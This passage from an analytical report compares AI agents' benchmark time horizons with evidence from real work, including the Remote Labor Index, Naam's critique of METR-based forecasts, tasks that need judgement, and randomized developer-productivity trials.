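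The Remote Labor Index offers a broader comparison because it covers paid freelance work such as architecture, video, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and an agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

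That is a sixfold increase, partly due to better scaffolds. Fable 5 still failed more than four in five projects, despite scoring 95% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks cover very different skills, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a coding score as a measure of general ability at work.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

OpenAI's figures are in human time, so they can be compared with METR's time horizons. The writer Ramez Naam did this in November 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He concludes that popular forecasts greatly overstate the length of the tasks agents can complete in real research.

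Naam compares the 80% horizons implied by data from inside OpenAI and Google with three estimates from forecasts and benchmarks. Two come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and has been used by forecasters to extend METR's chart. The third comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply.

| Estimated 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
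| --- | --- | --- |
| From the ECI, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| From the ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the second row gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. An agent with a 12-minute horizon would fail a fifth of the jobs that take a person 12 minutes, so someone would have to check nearly everything it did.

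Naam blames the way researchers select benchmark tasks. They need results that a program can grade as success or failure, so they choose clear-cut tasks and leave out much of the messiness of real work. He doesn't accuse METR of hiding this, and notes that it has been working on better benchmarks.

His OpenAI figure is easy to check roughly, because OpenAI's two time bands are just enough to determine METR's curve. If each band counts as a single task length near its middle (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), the results are:

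| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is a reasonable reading of the data, since it is close to 16 minutes. Both 80% horizons in the table are extrapolations, because they are far below two hours, the shortest task length used here.

The table also bears on Naam's second claim, that horizons inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict. At 80% success, the horizon barely changed between March and October. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest figure for its own tasks. Growth on real work therefore looks very slow at 80% success and only moderately slow at 50%.

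The gap between the two horizons widened because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, as with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Naam's choice of 80% is more relevant for unsupervised work.

### Three objections, and a problem with the hours

One of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since it is a general index and doesn't measure time. Converting it into hours adds a step that can introduce errors.

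METR's own results can serve as a check. Its 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. In the earlier examples, 80% horizons were between 9% and 25% of the 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be 3.6 to 10 hours. This is far below the 26.7 hours in the table, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably largely due to the conversion. But 3.6 to 10 hours is still 18 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes, so the objection barely weakens the ratios of 33 and 41.

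A more serious objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody screens a researcher's requests this way.

Impossible tasks have a particularly large effect on the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. The next table repeats the October calculation, assuming that a certain share of OpenAI's tasks in both bands was impossible and that the agents failed all of them.

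| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3 hours 31 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, about the share that OpenAI found to be broken in SWE-bench Pro, the 80% horizon would be nearly five times as long, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 7. The real share is unknown. A manager who wants to know how often a delegated job will get done should count impossible tasks too, but including them makes the comparison with METR's tasks unfair.

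The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. One sign of rapid progress there is Anthropic's estimate, reported by The Rundown AI, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

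METR also examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

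None of this gives a success rate on delegated tasks, so it can't settle whether Anthropic is ahead on Naam's measure. Epoch AI's trial is more direct evidence. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in October, and neither company's newest model met the employee standard in November. Anthropic seems unlikely to have a large lead over OpenAI on real work unless its unreleased models are very different.

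OpenAI and METR may also be basing task lengths on different kinds of people, which could matter more than any of these problems. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it estimates at 2 hours 13 minutes could take one of METR's contractors between 11 and 40 hours. At the top of that range, OpenAI's 50% horizon would match METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

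That would be a coincidence, since the ratio comes from a handful of tasks and OpenAI's agents include several models. But a large gap in hours can exist even if both measurements are right. Naam's comparison is good evidence against the claim that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can take over a week of an employee's work. It is much weaker evidence that METR has measured its own tasks wrongly. The factor of 33 also shouldn't be used to convert benchmark horizons into real ones.

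### Work that a program can't grade

Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such training is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success or may not know for months whether they succeeded. If agents are much weaker at this work, benchmarks with automatic grading will overstate their usefulness.

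Kinniment and colleagues tested this in METR's November 2026 update with tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The result for the evaluation designs is striking because public models could by then finish checkable tasks that take a person about a week. METR's staff design evaluations as part of their job, so they are well placed to recognise a good one. However, a standard that every model fails can't show how close they came or whether newer models are better. Two tasks are also a small sample of what people call judgement. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised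 by the results, but said much more work was needed.

Automatic grading can also miss problems in ordinary programming. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests in 38% of the attempts. In what METR calls holistic grading, its staff then read the code and judged that the projects could not merge any of it as it stood.

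Much of the code did the main thing the task required but had too few tests, poor documentation or messy formatting. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time it would take to do the whole task by hand. The agent's work could therefore still be useful to someone willing to finish it.

The maintainers who later reviewed passing patches from SWE-bench Verified judged them less harshly, but METR had told them to overlook missing tests, and most of the models were newer. The gap between passing the tests and meeting a project's standards therefore depends partly on what reviewers require.

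### Whether people get more done

An agent that fails often can still make people faster if checking and correcting its work takes less time than doing the task from scratch. The most direct test is to compare how long people take with and without AI.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

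The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. It is also a reason for caution about a survey in OpenAI's November report, which asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The answers show that respondents value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much faster respondents work with them.

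By 2025, models could fix many of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown surprised a lot of people. The set-up explains some of the slowdown, because the developers knew their projects far better than an agent or one of METR's contractors would, and they held the code to a high standard. A patch that only passed the tests might still have needed considerable work.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

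These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them by hand, and AI probably saves the most time on those tasks.

The same problem will affect any trial that asks people to give up a tool they depend on. METR has also tried automated analysis of agents' transcripts, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it relies on estimates of how long the work would have taken without it, and such estimates are often badly wrong.

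In a November 2026 pilot, METR found that people worked 1.8 times faster with a newer model, needing about 44% less time, a large change from the 19% slowdown of early 2025. But the pilot result is preliminary, and the three results come from different groups and tools, so they don't form a reliable trend line. They are consistent with agents having become much more useful, though by far less than their time horizons have grown. METR's 50% horizon grew about 40-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra.

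A team that finishes individual tasks faster doesn't necessarily deliver more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, compared AI's effects on different stages of software production. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release, which also includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. If writing code takes up 36% of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time. A team can then release about 30% more software. Even if writing the code took no time, the increase would be only 56%.

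The extra code may also be less valuable, either because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before or because more of the code needs correcting. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads didn't rise in line with coding activity, which is consistent with this explanation.

OpenAI expects a similar limit in its own research. As agents take over more tasks, those hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' time and slow down the rest. In October, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. This produces many results for people to judge, and researchers still find the agents weakest at judgement.
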